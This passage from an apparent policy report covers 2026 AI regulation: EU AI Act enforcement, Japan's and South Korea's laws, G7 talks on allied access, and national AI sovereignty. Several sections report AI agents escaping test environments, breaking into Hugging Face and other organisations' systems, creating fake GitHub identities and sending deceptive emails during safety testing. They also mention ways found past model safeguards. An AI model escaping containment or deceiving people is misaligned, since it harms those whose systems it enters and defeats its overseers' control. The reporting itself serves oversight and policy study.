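- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

Using compute as a presumption avoids the worst problem with a fixed threshold, because the Commission can exclude models above the threshold and include models below it. The threshold can still become outdated. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. The Commission can raise the figure without a new act of Parliament.

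### The code of practice

The Act does not explain how thoroughly a developer must test a model. Independent experts filled in much of the detail in a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter is only for models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. A company that refuses must show compliance in another way and can expect more questions.

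OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral were among the first to sign the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework for managing risk and sends the Commission a report on each model before releasing it. The developer still decides how much risk is acceptable, as in California, but the Commission can find that its precautions do not meet the Act's requirements. Once a developer learns that its model was involved in an incident, the code gives it two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

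### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not punish a developer that ignored these duties. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could face a fine of $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

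The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the evaluation procedure. Evaluators may ask for access to the weights, the source code and the servers that host the model, and for as much access as the developer's own employees have. They can make the developer switch off logging of their activity so that their test questions stay secret. Outside experts who carry out an evaluation must be independent of the developer, and the Commission checks this by reviewing at least the past 12 months of contracts between them.

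The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if the case is urgent, there is a risk of serious damage, and the developer appears to have broken the Act. It does not need a judge's permission, although the developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Anthropic's draft bill for the US Congress would require the Commerce Department to go to court first. The Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings before it imposes a fine.

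The Commission's power to demand weights could also bring it into conflict with the US government, as a similar British power could. Sending weights to Brussels is an export, and the US government could require a licence for it. The Commission could instead test the model on the developer's servers, but the June order against Anthropic prohibited that kind of foreign access too.

Staffing is another limit. In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. They have to oversee every developer that sells general-purpose models in the EU.

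### The agents that left their test environments

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 are the first test of these powers. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and broken into the systems of three organisations.

By early September, the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information but had not named the developers that received them. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that some developers received no request because they were already in close dialogue with her officials.

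In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The office asked about security, including whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of, and about outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. According to the European Commission, the panel of scientists held a special meeting on 9 October about models that escape control and AI that improves itself.

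Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisation based in the EU. The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it sent requests and is assessing the replies.

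### The dispute over the research exemption

According to MLex (2026), the Act does not apply to "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market or in service. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing models when the agents escaped, so some lawyers think that neither incident falls under the Act. MLex reports that lawmakers and legal experts have asked whether the EU should amend the Act. Virkkunen said in October that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

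Officials could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. The Act's text partly supports this, because developers of models with systemic risk must assess dangers that may come from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would have little effect if the law covered nothing before release. The companies could reply that the duty applies only once a model is on the market, and that a general duty cannot override a specific exemption.

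The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data about it. An accidental escape fits that definition badly, even though an agent that breaks into Hugging Face is acting in the real world.

A better argument may depend on which models escaped. The exemption covers only work done before a model goes on sale, so it should not apply if a company was testing a model it already sold in Europe. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also argues that a company may put a system "into service" by letting its own staff use it. On that reading, the Act could cover an agent doing ordinary work inside a company, or one in California whose answers go to employees in the EU.

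The Commission therefore has a reasonable case if the models were already on sale or in everyday use inside the company, and a much weaker one if they were experimental models that nobody outside the test had used. If the Commission loses, Parliament and the member states would have to change the law to cover a dangerous model before its release. A broad change could burden academics. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act's exceptions for scientific research already do not suit the way AI researchers work. An amendment could avoid this burden by applying only above a compute threshold that few universities can reach.

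### What the simplification package changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. Parliament had approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The regulation mainly gives companies more time to comply with the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

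| Rule | Before the package | After the package |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems used in areas such as hiring and education | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | The same, but systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 |
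| Systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or of children | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026, unless the provider has adequate safeguards and did not intend such use |
| Duties for general-purpose models | From 2 August 2025 | No change |

Frontier developers therefore got no delay in their main duties, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms, and they now have a stronger supervisor. The AI Office has sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT, so OpenAI does not have to deal with 27 national regulators over it. When the AI Office investigates such a system, its officials can copy records, question staff and enter the company's premises in the EU, but not an office in San Francisco. They can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover until the company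 cooperates.

The package made one concession to companies that, like Meta, refused to sign the code of practice. The original Act allowed the Commission to approve the code and give it general validity throughout the EU, which could have extended it to those companies. The amended article omits that power, though the Commission can still assess whether the code is adequate.

### Japan

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it has been fully in force since that September. The act mainly encourages AI research and use. It created an AI headquarters, led by the prime minister and including the whole cabinet, to draw up a national plan. It sets no compute threshold and does not require developers to test models before release or report incidents.

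Japan's AI act requires companies that develop or use AI to cooperate with government measures. When AI harms people's rights, the government can investigate, offer guidance and inform the public. It cannot fine a company for ignoring the guidance, but it can name the company publicly. Voluntary guidelines for business set out more detailed expectations. Japan's AI Safety Institute tests models with their developers' agreement.

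The government used this approach in October 2025, after OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 produced clips of well-known anime characters. It asked OpenAI not to infringe Japanese copyrights, and ministers mentioned the new act as a possible next step. OpenAI had already promised rights holders more control, so it is unclear whether the request worked. But the case shows that Japan's influence comes from OpenAI's office in Tokyo, its many Japanese customers and its good reason to avoid a public quarrel with the cabinet.

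Japan can also use its copyright, privacy and criminal laws, or refuse to buy a company's products. These measures work best on companies that care about their reputation in Japan. The approach leaves the government poorly informed about dangers inside a company, because officials have to know what to ask about and the company can answer incompletely without breaking the AI law.

### South Korea

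South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, so it applies to American developers. Companies must tell users when a product uses generative AI and label its output. Providers of "high-impact" systems, in areas such as health care, energy and lending, must manage risks and provide human oversight.

South Korea's frontier rules apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. The system must also use the most advanced technology and pose risks that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Its developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, have a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the science ministry. When the act took effect, the ministry said that no model in the world met the test. The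 largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 the year before, which suggests that the other conditions exclude even the largest models.

A foreign company with no address or office in South Korea must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of several tests, including annual revenue of 1 trillion won (about $700 million), AI service revenue of 10 billion won, or an average of one million Korean users a day. The representative submits the safety results and answers the ministry's questions, so officials have a contact inside the country.

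The largest fine is 30 million won, for failing to tell users about generative AI, failing to appoint a representative or disobeying an order to correct a violation. A developer that neglects its safety duties would first receive such an order and be fined only if it disobeyed. The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least a year, until 22 January 2027 or later, except perhaps in severe cases. The government wanted to give Korean start-ups time to adapt, but the delay helps large American companies just as much.

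### One American model in three jurisdictions

Suppose a company in Seattle trains a closed chatbot model with 5 × 10^25 operations, which is five times the EU's threshold and half of South Korea's. The company has no offices abroad, but it has more than a million daily users in South Korea.

| | European Union | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the model | Presumed to have systemic risk | No special class | Below the frontier threshold |
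| Before release | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks and prepare documents | Nothing compulsory under the AI law | No frontier safety duties |
| After release | Report serious incidents and keep risks under review | Cooperate with government requests | Tell users about the AI and label its output |
| Local representative | Required | Not required by the AI law | Required |
| Largest fine | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None | 30 million won |

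The model is also below California's threshold of 10^26, so the company's strictest duties for it come from a foreign government. If the company used slightly more than twice the compute, California's law would apply, and South Korea's safety duties might also apply.

If a Danish company adapted the model for use in hospitals, it would normally have no duties as a model developer, though it might have duties relating to the medical product. Under the Commission's guidelines, it would count as the developer of a new model if its own training used more than a third of the original compute (about 1.7 × 10^25 operations). Few companies that adapt models use nearly that much.

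If the company's agent, already on sale, breaks into a hospital network in Lyon, the company has five days to report a serious breach under the code, or two if the agent seriously disrupts the hospital's services. Neither Japan's nor South Korea's AI law would require a report if the hospital were in Osaka or Busan, although other laws might.

### The American complaint and the European reply

American officials and companies complain that the EU regulates an industry it largely lacks, and that American companies bear most of the cost. Vice-President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. President Trump later threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. Meta said the code of practice would slow the development and release of frontier models in Europe.

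Europeans reply that the EU has a right to set conditions for its own market, and that Mistral has to meet the same ones as OpenAI. This describes the law correctly. The duties depend on the model and where it is sold, not on the developer's nationality, so the AI Act is ordinary regulation and not a national control. American companies bear more of the burden because they sell most of the models above the threshold. The complaint about cost is stronger, but much of the safety work overlaps with what California requires and what the large developers had already promised. The copyright policy, the training summary and the notices to the Commission are more clearly new requirements.

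There is good evidence that American companies have delayed AI products in Europe.

| Product | Wider launch | Launch in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | May 2023 | July 2023 |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023, in the United States and Britain | May 2024 |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | April 2025 |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 |

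In 2024 and 2025, Meta released some open-weight models that process images, but their licences excluded people and companies based in the EU.

All of these cases came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Google delayed Bard after questions from Ireland's privacy regulator, and Apple blamed its delay on the EU's competition rules for large digital platforms. Companies do not always explain delays, and they may have reason to blame a regulator when a product is not ready. The cases are evidence that European regulation as a whole slows some releases, but they are weak evidence that the AI Act's rules for frontier models do so.

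Leading models have still reached Europe quickly since those rules began. OpenAI released GPT-5 there on the same day as in the United States, five days after the duties took effect. Europeans lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 because of the American order. Pisonero Hernández reports that Anthropic had also offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to a Mythos model. But the Commission has been able to fine model developers only since August 2026 and has not yet fined one, so these releases do not show what companies will do if enforcement becomes expensive for them.

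## Sharing frontier models among allies

Allied governments can regulate the American models sold in their countries, but they cannot make the United States keep selling them. After the June 2026 order cut off all foreigners from two Anthropic models, several allies asked the United States for more dependable access. An ally can get a restricted model in five ways, which differ mainly in who can withdraw access.

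| Route | What the ally gets | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| General release | Its people and companies use the model like anyone else | The developer, or the US government by ordering the developer to stop |
| List of approved users | Named organisations, such as a bank or a water company, use the model | The US government, by changing the list, or the developer |
| Government-to-government agreement | Washington promises to allow access on agreed terms | Either government; the developer may also decline to sell |
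| Testing by the ally's safety institute | Government experts study the model, often before its release | The developer, or the US government by order |
| Hosting on the ally's soil | The model runs in a data centre inside the country | The developer, by shutting it down, or the US government by ordering it to |

A formal agreement would be the hardest of these arrangements to end quietly, since breaking it would damage relations between two governments. Hosting a model domestically protects an ally less if the developer still runs the servers, because the ally could seize the machines but might find the weights encrypted and the keys in California. An ally with a working copy could keep using it after a cutoff but would get no more updates. Since November 2026, sending such a copy to London no longer automatically requires a licence, but BIS could still require one by letter.

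*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in one large public-private project. The allies would be part-owners instead of customers. The United States and its allies would still need to agree on where to keep the weights and who could veto their use. The companies that already have the best models would also have little reason to join.

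### The G7 talks at Evian

G7 leaders met at Evian-les-Bains in France from 15 to 17 June, three days after the order. Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, asked for an exemption so that British citizens and companies could use the two models again. An unnamed American official told the New York Post that exempting another country would be "completely illogical", according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026).

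Whether exempting Britain would have defeated the order's purpose depends on what that purpose was. The Commerce Department had justified the order by the risk that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would obtain the models. An exemption for Britain would have undermined that aim only if they could easily have obtained the models through Britain. The Biden administration had judged that Britain did not pose this problem for chips in January 2025, when it exempted companies from Britain and 17 other allies from needing individual licences. But the official also said that America was "making sure the technology is protected". If the aim was to keep the models in American hands, exempting any other country would have defeated it.

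Meanwhile, other American officials were discussing a compromise. At the opening dinner, representatives of several countries talked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, three diplomatic sources told Reuters. One of them said the partners could be countries or companies (The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*). The choice matters because it could determine which government selects the users. If Britain were the partner, the British government might decide which hospitals got the model, but if Washington approved hospitals one by one, it would make that decision itself. Approving users individually is also compatible with the refusal Starmer received, because Lutnick could reject an exemption for a whole country and still approve some users there.

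European leaders argued that sharing would also make Americans safer. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the summit that American and European financial systems are interconnected, so both sides would benefit if the EU used the best models (techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026)). President Emmanuel Macron of France wanted wider access to Mythos to protect energy, water and health networks, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*. These arguments make a stronger case for giving the model to a European bank's security team than to an advertising agency. Rose's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted Europe to catch up on technology, which would take much longer than gaining access to American models.

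On the last day the leaders had lunch with the heads of several AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules for AI, two people with knowledge of the discussion told CNBC (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Amodei wanted its members to cooperate on structured access to frontier models, trade in chips and critical components, and the risks of AI in hacking, bioterrorism and intelligence. The coalition would exclude China. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum to set testing standards and analyze risks impartially, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026).

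According to CNBC's sources, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could play a lead role in setting standards, but he declined to comment publicly. Accepting American leadership on standards is a smaller step than accepting American control over who gets a model. But the companies linked the two. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that common standards would be a "pathway" to continued access (Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026)). OpenAI stood to gain from such an arrangement, which would keep allied markets open and give American developers a large say in the rules.

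The summit produced no binding commitment on access. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to work with financial supervisors on frontier AI. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto judged Evian's digital commitments to be few but substantive. That judgment seems generous on access, because Starmer left without the models he had asked for.

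### From the summit to December 2026

Lutnick used the words "trusted partners" nine days later, in the letter that restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of American organisations. After the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic resumed an earlier plan to extend Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports. Before the order, organisations abroad in health care, communications, power and water had used it to look for flaws in their own systems.

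On 1 July the European Commission was still negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos, but it had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. EU officials were in the United States to arrange a regular dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity, but a Commission spokesman said that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". The United Arab Emirates also wanted to help design the controls. Omran Sharaf, its assistant foreign minister for science and technology, told Axios that trusted partners should apply similar standards instead of having them imposed.

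The administration's voluntary review of new models also involves choosing trusted partners, but for its own purposes. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the review quietly removes decisions about access from open politics. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) says the rules and the list of partners are both secret. An electricity company in Osaka, for example, therefore cannot find out how to qualify.

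*License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes the review as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's senior official for research and engineering, said in October that such controls can keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Michael does not run export policy, and he had long been in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. Still, if officials use export controls to discipline developers, foreign hospitals and banks could lose access to a model because of a quarrel in Washington that doesn't involve them.

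No trusted-partner agreement between the United States and another G7 country appears to have become public by early December. The Manchester Compact that Britain plans for 2027 concerns human oversight and disclosure of risks, not access to models. The United Nations held its first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July. It was open to all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), so it was poorly suited to negotiating how to share a restricted model.

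### The exports program and Pax Silica

Washington has two standing offers for its partners, though neither guarantees access to a model. One is the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025. Under the program, American companies form consortia to offer "full-stack" packages of chips, servers, cloud services, data systems, models, security and applications for fields such as health care. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The Commerce Department invited consortia to submit proposals in March 2026, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026).

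A country that buys a package gets a working system without assembling one itself, perhaps with cheap financing. It also accepts American technology at every layer and the American export rules that come with it. If the buyer's tax office ran on such a package, the US government could interrupt its supply of chips, its cloud service or its access to the model. The order that created the program gives buyers no right to continued service.

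Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri of the think tank CNAS see this as a commercial weakness, because many countries want to define AI sovereignty for themselves. They suggest that the packages include carefully evaluated open-weight models, credible local partners, and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even during processing (Boston Global Forum's *CNAS Insight* (2026)). Confidential computing would protect a ministry's data from its supplier, but of the three, only open weights would let the ministry keep the service running without the supplier's permission.

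Pax Silica is an agreement among governments about the AI supply chain. The United States launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration, and the first signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Israel. Members can take part in joint projects and investments in minerals, chips, energy and data centres. In return, they pledge to keep sensitive technology and infrastructure out of the hands of countries of concern, in practice mainly China. The declaration covers frontier models, but signing it does not entitle a country to use them.

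The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica in late June 2026, while Washington was still withholding Fable 5 from them. Jacob Helberg, the American under-secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, later defended the June curbs as a brief measure to keep infrastructure safe (Seth (2026), in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*). That reasoning is unconvincing for partners, whose power and water companies had been using Mythos for that purpose. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere told Axios that governments had decided to join Pax Silica, use American technology where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells to governments that want an alternative to American models, so he had an interest in making this claim, but the EU was doing much the same.

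### What British testers can do before a release

Ten governments founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members compare methods and run joint tests, but they don't have to give each other models, which usually belong to companies anyway.

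Britain's AI Security Institute has had far better access to frontier models than any other institute outside the United States. When Anthropic decided that its first Mythos model was too dangerous for general release, it let no other body outside the United States assess the model's safety, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. Within a week, the institute published a warning that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. Finding a way past a model's safeguards doesn't prove that an amateur could make a weapon, but developers would still much prefer to know about it before release.

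Testers can also see more of a model than paying customers can. In July 2026 the British institute turned off important safeguards on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and gave both models internet access. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Nolan reports that the models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute said the actions came from a few connected behaviours, and it is now building stricter network controls. An American official who wanted to restrict foreign testing could cite this case, although American companies had similar accidents that summer.

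Testing a model lets an ally learn what it can do, but not put it to use. After a test, British officials can tell a water company how good the newest model is at hacking, but the company still needs its own access to search its software for flaws with the model.

### Five Eyes members and other allies

Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, told CEPA that its partnership with the US government is "very robust" and rests on Britain's place in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. But membership can't be the whole explanation, because Canada, Australia and New Zealand are also members and were not asked to judge the first Mythos model. The British institute also started early, has respected researchers and, according to Rasser, spends about ten times as much as CAISI, its American counterpart.

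There is little sign that Five Eyes members get better treatment than other allies for ordinary use. The June order covered Britons and Canadians as well as Germans, and Starmer's request for an exemption failed. The EU had more trouble than Britain in getting Mythos for official study, but this may reflect the EU's poorer relations with Washington as much as any intelligence agreement. Among Five Eyes members, the sources report special treatment only for Britain, and only for testing.

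### A review agency that allies could rely on

Allies would have less to fear from American decisions if they could predict them. Martijn Rasser, a vice-president of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, proposes a permanent agency that would have 30 days to review the security of each frontier model before release, with outside validation and written findings. Congress would build the agency around CAISI and give it protected funding and leaders with fixed terms.

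If someone then reported a serious threat from a model, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim. It could issue a temporary order, but it would have to obtain independent validation and publish its reasons in writing within 30 days. The burden of proof would be on the government, an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline, and courts could review the result. Rasser matches the remedy to the problem:

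| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow way past the safeguards | A fix and monitoring |
| The model gives moderate help to people who misuse it | Release on conditions, with narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can get past | Temporary restrictions and compulsory fixes |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, a classified review and involvement of other agencies |

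If the agency had existed on Friday 12 June 2026, it would have had until Monday evening to check Amazon's report of a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic would have put the problem in the first row of the scale, while officials worried about the model's underlying hacking ability would have put it in the third. The scale would not have settled that dispute, but somebody would have had to decide it on evidence and record the reasons. Even a third-row rating would not have required cutting off every foreigner. However, a temporary order could have lasted up to 30 days, while the real one lasted 18.

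Under the plan, American and allied institutes would first recognise each other's security evaluations, then agree on common tests, and align their export controls only in the long run. Rasser would start with the existing network and add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Foreign companies would avoid a separate review in every country, and foreign governments would learn more about the American models they already use. Oxford Martin School's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* argues similarly from the British side that evaluators should give each other's countries assurances of safety, and accepts that no state can create such a system alone.

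### Capture, delay and unequal power

A regulator can be captured, meaning that it serves the companies it should supervise. Rasser responds to this risk by arguing that the present system is already worse, because the June shutdown began when one company's chief executive privately contacted a cabinet member with a claim that nobody independent checked. To protect the agency from capture, he would have Congress fund it from taxes instead of fees, accredit several competing evaluators, limit moves between the agency and industry, and make the agency's authority expire unless renewed. On 14 July, Hassabis proposed a different kind of body, modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that American stockbrokers pay for. Three days later, the White House was reviewing a plan of that kind, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. Rasser's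 version looks safer because developers could not threaten its budget.

But Rasser goes too far in calling the risk of capture "strictly less" than it is today. Companies would have years to win over a permanent agency, and few people outside the industry can judge a frontier model. Fixed terms may not keep politics out either. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission long before their terms ended. Written findings are probably the better protection, because outsiders can check them no matter who runs the agency.

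The risk of delay depends on how much of the 30-day review developers can run alongside their own safety tests. Rasser expects most of it to overlap. Even if none did, 30 days would be a quarter of a four-month lead over Chinese laboratories, which is the low end of current estimates. That delay would be significant but predictable, so customers could plan around it more easily than around a sudden cutoff. A staff shortage could make the delay much longer. CAISI has about 30 people and has received some $30 million since 2024, whereas the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that a properly equipped CAISI would need $84 million a year. If Congress required reviews without funding them, releases would wait in a queue.

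Unequal bargaining power is the hardest of these problems to fix. Mutual recognition works best between bodies that each have something to offer. Britain can offer skilled testers, but most allied institutes lack the computing power, model access and security-cleared staff for a full review, so in practice they would be accepting American results. The allies most important to the chip supply chain have more to bargain with, and they already bear economic costs from American policy. Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States must acknowledge and offset the uneven costs its chip controls impose on allied economies. South Korea or the Netherlands could reasonably ask for dependable access to models as part of that compensation.

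Recognising an ally's tests would also not oblige Washington to share the model with that ally. A model could pass every evaluation in London and still be subject to an American export order the next day, because Rasser leaves export controls until last. Congress could close this gap by barring officials from denying recognised partners a model that has passed review, except through the same 72-hour procedure. The developer could then challenge a cutoff in an American court on clear grounds, which Anthropic did not have in June. The partners would still depend on a law that a later Congress could repeal.

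## National models, computing power and ownership

Allies that cannot count on American promises can try to depend less on the United States. On 14 June 2026, two days after the US order against Anthropic, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told reporters in Ireland that "it is never a good idea to have one option". Gillies and Ma (2026) report in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* that he blamed nobody for the situation, but said it would be a mistake to accept it and not "build out and diversify". More than 70 per cent of Canada's exports go to the United States, and Carney linked AI to his plan to double exports to other countries within a decade.

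Carney ran the central banks of Canada and England before he entered politics. *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* (Stan, 2026) reports that he likened dependence on a few models to the links between banks that spread the 2008 crisis.

### How other allies reacted

European politicians from different parties were alarmed. Rennolds (2026) collected responses from France, Britain and the Netherlands in *'Wake-up call'*. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP who had just resigned as armed forces minister, said British hospitals had been piloting Fable 5. The model had been on sale for only three days, so few hospitals can have relied on it yet.

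The European Commission was more restrained. Its spokesman said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Earlier that month, the Commission had proposed giving European firms an advantage in bidding for governments' most sensitive cloud and AI work (The Star, 2026, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*). The order therefore strengthened the case for a policy the EU was already pursuing.

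Japan and South Korea had only just gained access to Anthropic's restricted models. On 2 June Japan's finance minister announced that the government and some Japanese financial institutions were joining Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cybersecurity programme (Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance*, 2026). The Korean participants were Samsung Electronics, SK hynix, SK Telecom and the government's internet security agency, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls... Sovereign AI Gains Momentum*. Herald Business reports that the Korean participants had received their credentials but were not yet actively using the model. South Korea therefore lost little immediately, although its National Security Office led the response.

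Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, thinks many Europeans misread the order. In *The Anthropic episode*, he argues that the order was not a "kill switch" aimed at Europe, because Americans lost the two models too and Anthropic's other models kept running. In his view, officials probably wanted the models withdrawn for everyone and used export law because no other power was readily available. He accepts that the dependence is real. His argument should make allies less afraid that Washington wants to harm them, but losing a model would do a hospital the same harm whatever Washington intended.

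### Six layers of dependence

Politicians use "AI sovereignty" for very different aims, though few governments expect to make everything AI requires themselves. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether the British government meant a complete national set of hardware, software and data, the minister replied that sovereignty was "not just about controlling AI models" but about having leverage over key parts of the supply chain (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance wrote with the Carnegie Endowment after a workshop in June, prefers the term "AI agency", meaning a country's ability to carry out choices in its own interest.

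It is easier to see what a country depends on by taking an AI service apart.

| Layer | What a foreign government could still stop | How soon users would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | New deliveries, replacements and the maker's software updates | Months or years, because installed chips keep working |
| Data centre | Imported power and cooling equipment; a foreign owner's further investment | Years |
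| Cloud operator | Service from any operator under its law, even in a building on the ally's soil | Hours |
| Model | Hosted access, and new versions of a downloaded model | Hours for hosted access; months for a downloaded model |
| Data | Access to data that a company under its law holds | Hours |
| Staff | Technical help from its own citizens and companies | Weeks or months |

Governments usually begin with data centres, because voters can see them and they bring construction jobs. But in a sudden cutoff, who operates a data centre matters more than where it is. American law can also require an American operator to hand over data stored abroad, so keeping medical records in Frankfurt does not by itself prevent American authorities from obtaining them. The Centre for European Reform's *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?* cites American sanctions on International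 Criminal Court officials as an earlier example of Europe's exposure to American pressure.

In December 2024 the Canadian government promised the Toronto developer Cohere up to C$240 million towards computing power in a new Canadian data centre. CoreWeave, an American company, was to operate the centre using Nvidia's chips. If a Canadian ministry ran a Cohere model there, the model, the data and the building would all be in Canada, but the US government could still order CoreWeave to stop serving the ministry. The ministry could then keep using the model only if it had a copy of the weights and had reserved chips with a Canadian operator. Reserving those chips might cost little compared with the C$240 million, and would remove the quickest way to cut the ministry off.

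### Five national programmes

The allies' public programmes pay for different things, so their budgets are hard to compare, but their computing power is easier to compare. In the following table, a Blackwell chip counts as 2.3 of Nvidia's older H100s. The last column compares each programme with the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, which has the computing power of 1,475,000 H100s.

| | Public money | Computing power | Share of Colossus 2 |
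|---|---|---|---|
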